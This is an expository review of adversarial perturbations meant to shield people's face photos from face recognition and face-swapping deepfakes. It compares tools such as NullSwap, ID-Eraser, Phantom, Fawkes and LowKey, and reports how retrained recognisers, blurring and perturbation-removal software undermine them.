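One perturbation can often mislead both, because most current face-swapping models contain a face recogniser. The swapper uses it to identify the face it should draw, so a perturbation that hides a person from recognisers can also make the swapper draw somebody else. In one recent test, noise computed only on recognisers prevented 85% to 96% of swaps from matching the person in the photo. The effect is weaker when the swapper's recogniser differs from the ones used to compute the noise, and it may disappear with software that edits a photo directly.

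### Where the perturbation acts in a swap

A face swap combines two pictures. The source photo supplies the identity, and the target picture supplies the pose, expression, lighting and background. A typical swapper works as follows:

1. It finds the face in each picture and crops it.
2. A face recogniser, called the identity encoder, turns the source face into an embedding.
3. A generator turns the target picture into internal features that describe pose, expression and lighting.
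4. The generator injects the source embedding into those features.
5. It draws the new face, and the software pastes this into the target picture.

If f is the identity encoder, s the source photo, t the target picture and G the generator, then

swap = G(f(s), t)

Luo, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ID-Eraser*, list eight swappers with such an encoder. One uses ArcFace directly, and most of the others have a module under a name of their own. SimSwap, a model from 2020 that many defence papers attack, injects the embedding by adaptive instance normalisation. For a set of feature values h and an embedding e, this computes

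new h = a(e) · (h − mean of h) / (standard deviation of h) + b(e)

The subtraction and division remove the average and spread of the target's features. Small trained layers compute the numbers a(e) and b(e) from the embedding, and these then set a new average and spread that suit the source person.

In this design, the generator gets information about the source person only through the embedding. A dodging perturbation δ makes f(s + δ) point away from f(s) in the second step. The protected photo still looks like the source person, but the generator turns the wrong embedding into visible features. This attack can produce a convincing picture of someone else, whereas disruption attacks like those of Ruiz and colleagues are meant to ruin the output. The person protecting the photo needs only surrogate recognisers, not access to the swapper.

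Many earlier defences alter the target picture instead. Luo and colleagues object that a forger who has the victim's face can paste it into an unprotected picture. A dodging perturbation on the target would also achieve little, because the swap replaces that person's identity anyway. In *NullSwap*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) add that the scandal usually affects the person whose face the forger inserts, and that people in the original footage may not need protection. This last claim is less clear for sexual footage, which still shows the original person's body.

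### Three ways to mislead the encoder

NullSwap trains a group of small networks that protect a photo in one pass. They extract features of the face, compute a perturbation from them, add random noise and rebuild the photo with the perturbation blended in. Training lowers the similarity between the original and protected photos on ArcFace and FaceNet, while other loss terms keep the photo looking natural. The weight given to each recogniser's loss changes during training, and a loss that is steady but improving slowly gets more weight. Training does not use a face-swapping model.

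ID-Eraser starts from the photo's ArcFace embedding e and changes it to

e′ = e + α · tanh(N(e))

where N is a small network, tanh limits each number to between −1 and 1, and α is 0.05. A second network then redraws the photo from the original picture and e′. Training rewards a finished photo whose ArcFace embedding is unlike e.

Luo and colleagues call this protection in feature space and contrast it with pixel noise. But increasing α tenfold weakened the protection against SimSwap, so the altered embedding may matter less than the redrawing network, which also receives the original photo and is trained directly to mislead ArcFace. In that respect, the network resembles the one-pass attack generators described earlier.

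*Phantom*, from researchers at Samsung, uses pixel noise of up to 16/255, confined to the face. A generator first draws an artificial face u with the same layout and style as the photo x but a slightly different identity. Over 200 steps, the software then adjusts the protected photo x′ to

minimise cos(f(x′), f(x)) − 0.5 · cos(f(x′), f(u))

on three surrogate recognisers, with a penalty for visible changes. The artificial face gives the noise a direction in which little changes except identity, whereas a random stranger would also differ in pose and texture. Its main benefit is to the photo's appearance. A single fixed target face protected photos from recognisers about as well but left them looking less natural.

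### How well the same photo works against both

| | NullSwap | ID-Eraser | Phantom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical change per colour value, out of 255 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Recognisers rank the right person first, no protection | 88.5% | 88.0% | 88.6% |
| Recognisers rank the right person first, with protection | 56.5% | 30.1% | 5.0% |
| ArcFace similarity between protected and unprotected swaps | 0.334 | 0.547 | – |
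| Swaps that do not match the person | – | – | 84.9% to 96.4% |

All the figures are for CelebA-HQ, and the first row is estimated from each method's PSNR. Each recognition rate is an average over four recognisers, but the papers used different sets of recognisers and photos, so small differences between columns mean little.

ID-Eraser hides photos from recognisers better than NullSwap, but it may not be better against swappers. Luo and colleagues leave NullSwap out of their face-swapping comparison. On all four swappers that both papers tested, NullSwap's published similarity is lower than ID-Eraser's. For example, it is 0.217 against 0.419 on SimSwap and 0.398 against 0.625 on E4S. The target pictures differed, which may explain part of the gap.

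Luo and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.504 across five swappers, the mean of 0.547 from ArcFace and 0.461 from another recogniser, VGGFace. These scores measure the similarity between a swap made from the protected photo and one made from the original, not between a swap and the person. Both swaps use the same target picture, and features inherited from it could raise their similarity. Still, an ArcFace score of 0.547 would count as a match at the lenient thresholds of about 0.33 mentioned earlier.

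NullSwap's low score of 0.310 on a swapper called DiffSwap has a related problem, because DiffSwap's own instability probably accounts for part of it. Older perturbations that left similarities of about 0.9 or more on the other swappers left only about 0.66 on DiffSwap, which evidently draws somewhat different faces from nearly the same input.

Comparing the swap with the victim's original photo is more informative. Luo and colleagues made this comparison using two commercial services that score similarity out of 100. ID-Eraser lowered the average score across five face-swapping models from 76.5 to 35.6 on Tencent's service and from 84.0 to 53.9 on Baidu's. They give no match thresholds, so the share of swaps that the services would have rejected is unknown.

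*Phantom* reports results from a recogniser that was not used to compute the noise. The noise raised the share of CelebA-HQ swaps that failed to match the person from under 1% to 96.1% on UniFace, 96.4% on SimSwap and 84.9% on INSwapper, which the commercial service Picsi.Ai uses. The recogniser's match thresholds would accept one stranger in 100, and stricter ones would have rejected even more of these swaps.

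A photo that fools recognisers does not always fool swappers. With DiffAM, the makeup method described earlier, recognisers failed to rank the right person first for 68% of photos, but only 26% to 46% of the swaps failed to match. *Phantom* attributes this to swappers separating identity from style, which means they can discard the makeup as style. DiffAM also aims at impersonation, which does not have to move a face far from its original identity. The two tests also differ, because a photo can lose first place in a search more easily than a swap can fall below a lenient match threshold.

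A swapper's ordinary errors can also make a defence look better than it is, because even an unprotected swap copies the person imperfectly. Baek, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation*, therefore propose a calibrated ratio:

1 − d(x, G(x)) / d(x, G(x′))

Here d is the distance between identities, G(x) is the swap made from the original photo, and G(x′) is the swap made from the protected photo. If the unprotected swap is 0.50 away from the person and protection raises this to 0.75, the ratio is 0.33. A defence that changes nothing scores zero, even if the swapper is poor.

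These scores all come from face recognisers, but a fake usually does harm when people believe it. Wang and colleagues describe obvious differences in some of the NullSwap swaps, while others differ only in details of the nose, mouth and cheeks. A friend of the victim might still recognise a face that the software fails to match, or might reject a swap that the software accepts.

### Do identity encoders cancel out pixel noise?

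Luo and colleagues argue that pixel noise cannot stop modern face swappers, because identity encoders are trained to ignore small changes in pixels. In their tests, three older noise methods left the swaps almost unchanged, with average similarities of about 0.95 to swaps made from unprotected images. But those methods were designed mainly to disrupt attribute editors, so the result shows only that encoders ignore noise aimed at other models.

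Noise aimed at the swapper works much better. Li and colleagues, who developed AEGIS, recomputed the noise from six methods with full access to SimSwap. On CelebA photos, four of the six reduced the average ArcFace similarity between the swap and the person to between 0.27 and 0.30. Anti-Forgery, one of the other two, had almost no effect in Luo and colleagues' tests, but with access to SimSwap it pushed the similarity below 0.4 for 24.5% of CelebA photos and 87.5% of LFW photos.

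These experiments assume that the person protecting a photo knows which swapper the forger will use. Baek and colleagues compared seven defences on eight generators and warn that the best white-box results often reflect overfitting to one model. For example, in Luo and colleagues' tests, DF-RAP, a noise method developed with SimSwap in mind, lowered ArcFace similarity to 0.549 on SimSwap but only to between 0.876 and 0.932 on four other swappers.

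*Phantom* is the strongest evidence against the general claim, because its noise is generated using only recognisers and still works on three swappers. The older TIP-IM also uses pixel noise and recognisers, and 44% to 74% of swaps made from its perturbed images failed to match. ID-Eraser changes pixels by about as much as *Phantom* does, judging by their PSNR. It matters more whether the perturbation targets a recogniser like the one in the swapper.

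The claim has more support when someone processes the photo first. Yao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping* that noise could halve the identity similarity of SimSwap's output, but blurring the photo restored the similarity unless the noise was designed to withstand blur. *Phantom* and ID-Eraser kept most of their effect after compression and blur, though the published tests measured this on recognisers, not on finished swaps.

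### When the link fails

A swapper's encoder may respond to different features from the surrogates. Training NullSwap on FaceNet alone reduced FaceNet's accuracy from 91.8% to 54.6% but left ArcFace's at 84.3%. Training it on ArcFace alone left FaceNet's at 75.8%. Using both with adjustable weights gave the lowest average accuracy over four recognisers. ID-Eraser, which relies on ArcFace, was also least effective on E4S and BlendFace, two swappers with different encoders.

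Some swappers have no general identity encoder. Early deepfake programs trained a separate encoder and decoder for each person, so they learned a face from many photos instead of from one embedding. In *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) target a different shared part, the face detector that finds and crops the face before training or swapping. If the detector misses the face, the later steps receive the wrong part of the picture. They tested the attack on five face detectors and eleven deepfake models.

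Attribute editing and reenactment are harder to stop by hiding an identity. An editor such as StarGAN edits the photo directly and can preserve most of the face. A dodging perturbation might survive the edit and stop a recogniser from identifying the person, but people would still see the same person with different hair or a new expression.

Disrupting the edit does not necessarily hide the person. In Li and colleagues' tests, a method called Venom visibly disrupted 98.8% of StarGAN's edits, but the faces had an average similarity of 0.720 to the originals. AEGIS disrupted slightly fewer, 95.5%, but lowered the similarity to 0.111.

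Identity encoders are also used outside face swapping. Arc2Face combines ArcFace with a diffusion model to generate pictures of a person in new poses and settings. By querying Arc2Face, AEGIS reduced the average similarity between the generated pictures and the person to 0.070. Because AEGIS queried Arc2Face directly, this result does not show whether noise computed on a separate recogniser would transfer.

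### Effects on deepfake detectors

A protective perturbation can change how easily a detector spots the resulting fake. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *DeepFake Disrupter*, made this part of the objective. They trained a network P that adds a perturbation P(x) to a photo x. With D as a detector's score for "real", its loss is

−L(G(x + P(x)), G(x)) + c₁ · [‖P(x)‖ − ε]₊ + c₂ · D(G(x + P(x))) + c₃ · (1 − D(x + P(x)))

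The first term rewards damage to the fake, and the second penalises a perturbation larger than ε. The third makes the fake easier to detect, and the fourth keeps the detector classifying the protected photo as real. The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ weight the terms.

The table gives the approximate share of fakes that an Xception-based detector labelled as real. The figures follow from the published precision and recall, assuming equal numbers of real and fake images.

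| Generator | No protection | Disruption only | DeepFake Disrupter |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN (attribute editing) | 72% | 56% | 16% |
| GANimation (expression editing) | 65% | 42% | 21% |
| First Order Motion (reenactment) | 57% | – | 7% |

A separate test in the same paper gives 10%, 3% and 13% for the last column, so the exact rates are uncertain. The middle column, from the method of Ruiz and colleagues, shows that a visibly distorted fake can still pass an automated check. None of the three generators has an identity encoder like those in face swappers.

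Noise can also help a detector without being designed to. According to *Anti-Forgery* (2022), one detector's accuracy on StarGAN fakes rose from 70.7% to more than 87% when the source photos carried the method's perturbation. The distortion probably gave the detector more to find.

Perturbations meant to help detectors may sometimes make them less accurate. Wang and colleagues tested whether perturbations trained with one detector also help others to spot GANimation's fakes, and most did. But in one combination, protecting the photos lowered Xception's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.74 to either 0.61 or 0.68. The exact score is unclear because the paper's table and text disagree about which detector was used for training.

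False alarms on protected photos were rare in the same study. Xception labelled 98% of protected photos real, compared with 99% of ordinary ones, but the fourth loss term is designed to produce this result and the test used only 100 photos. For a second detector, ResNet-18, the paper reports that 97% to 98% of ordinary photos passed as real in one test, but recall figures elsewhere in the paper imply only 60% to 68%.

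Watermarks raise a similar problem because they also alter genuine photos before those photos reach a detector. *Are Watermarks Bugs for Deepfake Detectors?* (2024) proposes AdvMark, a watermark that records where a picture came from and also helps existing detectors classify it correctly, without retraining.

The published evaluations of NullSwap and ID-Eraser include no deepfake detectors. The two methods may have little effect on the swap itself, because the generator receives an embedding rather than the altered pixels. The protected photos are more likely to cause problems. ID-Eraser redraws the whole picture with a neural network, which could leave traces that a detector associates with fakes. A website that screens uploads for adversarial noise might also reject a protected photo.

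## Do protective perturbations keep people's photos safe?

A protective perturbation can work well against the software it was designed for, but the protection often doesn't last. Once somebody has copied a protected photo, the person in it can't change the perturbation on that copy, but whoever holds the copy can switch to other software or process the photo first. In published tests, newer or retrained recognisers undid most of the protection, and blurring the photos undid protection against face swapping in many cases.

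### The person in the photo becomes the attacker

In most of the attacks described so far, a forger or impostor tries to get past a system that protects other people. With protective perturbations, the person in the photo is the attacker, and the company or abuser who runs the model is the defender. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) use the terms this way in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, although they point out that the "defender" is the one invading somebody's privacy.

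The reversal also changes who moves last, because someone who posts a protected photo has to act before the other side does. Let x + δ be that photo, y a new photo of the same person, and f₁, f₂ and so on the recognisers that a company uses over the years, with thresholds τ₁, τ₂ and so on. The protection lasts only if

cos(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(y)) < τᵢ for every i

If each new recogniser had an independent 10% chance of matching the two photos despite the protection, the protection would survive ten recognisers only 35% of the time. The person who posts the photo also can't tell whether the protection worked, because the company keeps its recogniser private, but the company can usually download the protection tool and study it.

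This argument doesn't depend on how the photo was altered, so it also applies to makeup-based methods and ID-Eraser. It applies less to patterns that people wear, such as the face paint in *Adversarial Camouflage*, because the wearer can change the pattern. But whoever runs the camera can store the pictures and search them again with a better recogniser.

### Fawkes and LowKey

Two free tools made this kind of protection widely known. Both were developed in response to companies such as Clearview AI, which had collected more than 3 billion photos from the web to build a face search engine.

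Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, set out to corrupt the data from which a company builds its recogniser. Suppose that Alice wants to post a photo x. The software picks a photo t of somebody who looks very different to a recogniser f, and then solves

minimise the distance between f(x + δ) and f(t), with the visible change below a set limit

Shan and colleagues call the result a cloak. People still see Alice, but a recogniser trained on her cloaked photos associates her name with the wrong region of the embedding space. When a street camera later takes an ordinary photo of her, its embedding falls outside that region, and the recogniser misidentifies her as someone else.

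Shan and colleagues report that their protective perturbations, called cloaks, prevented recognition at least 95% of the time, and every time on services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. When half of a person's training photos were uncloaked, the success rate stayed above 80% only with a second, invented identity. They warn that a company with many uncloaked photos of a person could defeat the method.

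Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, object that large recognition systems don't train on each person they look for. They use a fixed network and search a gallery for the closest embedding. LowKey therefore attacks the matching step, by moving the gallery photo's embedding away from the person's real one. In outline, it looks for the altered photo x′ that will

maximise the average of ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖² + ‖f(G(x′)) − f(x)‖² over four recognisers f − α · LPIPS(x′, x)

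G is a blur, so the second term makes the perturbation work on a blurred copy as well. The last term penalises visible changes.

Cherepanova and colleagues applied each tool to the gallery photos of 100 people and then searched for those people with new, unaltered photos. The table shows how often the services found the right person. For Amazon's service, the gallery also held a million photos of strangers.

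| Search | Unprotected gallery photos | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, first result | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, top 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, first result | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

The middle row matters most for police searches, where an officer looks through a list of candidates. Fawkes made almost no difference there.

It is unclear why Fawkes did so much worse than in its developers' own tests. Cherepanova and colleagues criticise those tests for using a gallery of only 50 photos, but a larger gallery should make hiding easier, because it contains more strangers who could be matched by mistake. They acknowledge that LowKey doesn't always work and that a recogniser built to be robust might get around it.

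### What later recognisers do to photos already online

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both tools on photos of 530 celebrities. In each run, they protected every photo the company had collected of one celebrity, and the recogniser then had to identify that person in new, unaltered photos. They repeated this with 20 different celebrities. The tools worked against an older recogniser called WebFace, whose error rate was 55% to 77% for protected people, compared with 8% for everyone else.

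A company that knows about the tools can retrain its recogniser. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran photos of 265 other people through the tools and trained WebFace to recognise each person both with and without the perturbation. Afterwards, WebFace's error rate was no higher for protected people than for the average person. This retraining is easier than ordinary adversarial training, in which the attack adapts to the model as it learns, because the perturbation stays the same.

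A company that knows nothing about the tools can wait for a better recogniser. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate only on WebFace, the model its developers had used to compute the cloaks. Version 1.0, from April 2021, fooled one recogniser 100% of the time and worked on several older ones, but it failed on MagFace, a newer design. LowKey fooled MagFace, but a recogniser that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built from CLIP had an error rate of only 16% against it, about twice that model's ordinary rate.

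The dates only partly fit the argument about waiting. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP in the same month as LowKey, so some of these perturbations may have failed because they didn't transfer to an unfamiliar model. A separate experiment with ImageNet photos isolates the effect of time better. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues computed perturbations on four networks that were current in 2015. These cut the networks' accuracy from 93% to zero, where an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the top five. A network from December 2015 still got 36% of the altered photos right, and a vision transformer from 2020 got 86%. Progress in between was uneven, with some networks from 2019 getting only 61%.

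A more robust recogniser may be less accurate on ordinary photos, which could discourage a company from using one. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided this loss of accuracy by running MagFace first and using a robust model only when MagFace's confidence was low. Fewer than 2% of ordinary photos needed both models, and the combination was at least as accurate as MagFace alone.

The company can also look for unprotected photos. A small network detected protected photos with 99.8% precision and recall, so a company could discard them. A single unprotected photo among the protected ones greatly weakened both tools. Most adults had photos online before 2020, and a company could use only those.

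These tests involved one protected person at a time and neatly cropped celebrity photos, which may have made the company's task easier. But they counted only the top match, which favours the protected person.

### How the developers responded

Clearview's chief executive had made a similar argument in 2020, saying that it was too late for such a tool and that Clearview could train on cloaked photos. Ben Zhao, one of the Fawkes developers, replied in an article by his university's computer science department, UChicago CS, that training on cloaked photos would corrupt the model because the company wouldn't know which photos were cloaked. He also expected people's cloaked photos to outnumber their older ones over time.

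The retraining experiment answers Zhao's first point, because a company can cloak photos itself and so know which ones are altered. Whether his second point holds depends on how the recogniser works. If it learns one description of Alice from all her photos, cloaking most of them can distort that description. If it searches for the closest photo, one good match is enough to identify her, however many of her other photos are cloaked.

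According to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition*, the developers of Fawkes saw signs in early 2021 that Microsoft's service had trained against it, and they updated the software. The update could protect new photos, but not the ones people had already posted. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues simulated someone who had protected half of their photos with the old version and half with the new one, version 1.0. The recogniser that version 1.0 had always fooled made errors only 6% of the time in this simulation.

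By the end of 2021, several of the Fawkes developers had accepted much of the criticism. In *SoK*, a survey of tools against face recognition, Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021) conclude that no tool gives strong protection against recognisers that keep improving. Because faces change slowly, a company can keep trying for years and has to succeed only once. They suggest looking for perturbations with provable guarantees, or for ways to keep photos out of recognition systems altogether.

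### Face swaps after blurring and other changes

Changing a protected photo may be enough to let a forger make a face swap, even without a better model. Yao and colleagues tested this with 30 transformations, including noise, blur, compression, colour changes and cropping. They ran the test on 1,000 pairs of faces and one face-swapping model, SimSwap, to which they had full access. They used ArcFace to score how closely each swap resembled the person in the protected photo.

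Without protection, the average similarity was 0.52. Perturbations optimised to survive noise lowered it to between 0.27 and 0.32 when noise was added to the photo, but after blurring it was 0.52 to 0.53, about the same as without protection. Perturbations optimised for blur lowered it to between 0.24 and 0.28 for blurred photos. Optimising for one kind of blur also made perturbations fairly effective against noise and colour changes. Optimising for changes of hue helped little, with an average similarity of 0.47 over all the tests.

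Standard expectation over transformation (EOT) samples all transformations equally often, including the unhelpful ones. Yao and colleagues instead trained a network to choose which transformations to sample for each photo and how strong to make them. They rewarded the network more when the perturbation still disrupted the swap after a range of transformations. The table gives the average similarity on photos that the network had not seen in training, with lower scores meaning better protection.

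| Protection | Photo unchanged | Noise | Blur | Compression | Geometric changes | Average over all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 0.495 | 0.529 | 0.498 | 0.438 | 0.482 |
| PGD | 0.192 | 0.355 | 0.521 | 0.366 | 0.363 | 0.360 |
| DF-RAP | 0.284 | 0.387 | 0.489 | 0.359 | 0.371 | 0.375 |
| Standard EOT | 0.304 | 0.359 | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.293 | 0.322 |
| Learned choice | 0.181 | 0.258 | 0.234 | 0.236 | 0.255 | 0.238 |

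Yao and colleagues describe the improvement as 26% higher average robustness, meaning that average similarity is 26% lower than with standard EOT (0.238 compared with 0.322). This doesn't mean that the method protects 26% more photos, and many swaps could still match the person even though the average is lower. Compared with the unprotected score of 0.482, standard EOT lowers the similarity by 0.160 and the learned choice lowers it by 0.244, about 50% more.

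The forger may also use a transformation that the person protecting the photo didn't prepare for. When Yao and colleagues tested on categories of transformation they had left out of the optimisation, the learned choice scored 0.280, compared with 0.507 without protection. Standard EOT, which prepared for other transformations, scored 0.364. This was worse than the 0.335 for plain PGD, which prepared for none. All these perturbations came from SimSwap's gradients, and a forger could use a different face swapper.

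### Removing the perturbation

Other researchers have tried to clean protected pictures before training a generator on them. Most of this work is about art, because tools such as Glaze and Mist are meant to stop generators from copying a painter's style.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze, Mist and the method described earlier for photos of people, Anti-DreamBooth. They trained Stable Diffusion on works by ten artists, once with protected pictures cleaned with ordinary image software and once with unprotected ones. Five people then compared each pair of resulting pictures. If the protection had no effect left, they should prefer the picture from the cleaned works half the time.

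With the best cleaning method, the median for each tool was above 40%, so little protection remained. Glaze often failed even without cleaning. People preferred the imitation from protected works in 30% of comparisons, simply because Hönig and colleagues used a slightly different training program from the one in Glaze's own tests. Results varied between artists, who cannot check in advance how well the protection will work.

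Glaze's developers released a version that resists the methods in the study. As with Fawkes, the update doesn't protect pictures already online, and Hönig and colleagues expect new methods to defeat it.

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, take advantage of the tools being public, much as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did. Their software learns from examples what a tool's perturbations look like. It then estimates the perturbation in a new picture and subtracts it:

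cleaned picture = protected picture − estimated perturbation

NightShade is a tool that protects pictures and is meant to corrupt image generators. LightShed detected pictures protected by NightShade with 99.98% accuracy and removed the protection, according to the University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a doctoral student. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that LightShed works on several families of perturbation and describes this as a sign that they share a regular structure. A less regular perturbation might be harder to remove.

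Removing protective perturbations no longer requires a specialised program. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general-purpose image models defeated six protection schemes in eight case studies, without training on protected pictures.

Results for art don't carry over exactly to faces, because a face swap has to preserve one person's features, while a style can survive the loss of some detail. But in the tests by Ren and colleagues described earlier, cleaning also worked on face photos, undoing most of the attack's effect on Amazon's service.

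### Is partial protection worth having?

The developers of Fawkes never promised complete safety. Emily Wenger said in 2020 that they did not expect it to solve all privacy violations, but wanted to give individuals some power to fight back. Zhao hoped to make face recognition harder and more expensive for companies that don't ask for consent. The developers also assumed that such a company wants to recognise millions of people and has no special interest in any one of them, so it might not bother to retrain its model for a small minority of users.

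Partial protection seems most useful against casual misuse. Someone who copies a classmate's photo into a face-swapping app may not know that it carries a perturbation, or may not think to blur the photo. Websites often compress images automatically, and in Yao and colleagues' tests, the best method kept most of its effect after compression. But the perturbation would still have to work on the app's own model, and the developer could add a cleaning step for every user.

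The main argument against these tools is that they give people false confidence. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that people who would otherwise have kept their photos offline might post them because they trust the tool. If the protection later fails, those people have less privacy than if they had never used it. Hönig and colleagues make the same point about artists.

How much harm this does depends on what people would have posted anyway. Someone who would share holiday photos regardless gains from even a few months of protection. But the tool could be dangerous for someone hiding from a stalker, because a stalker looking for one particular person has reason to keep trying. Neither group of critics measured how the tools change what people post.

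Protecting photos can carry other risks. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that police might take an interest in people whose photos show signs of tampering. Wenger and colleagues add that a recogniser misled by a protected photo may identify an innocent third person, who could then be arrested for something the user did.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need laws restricting face recognition, rather than better perturbations. Wenger and colleagues suggest that social networks could limit mass copying of photos and protect every picture of a person, including those that friends upload.
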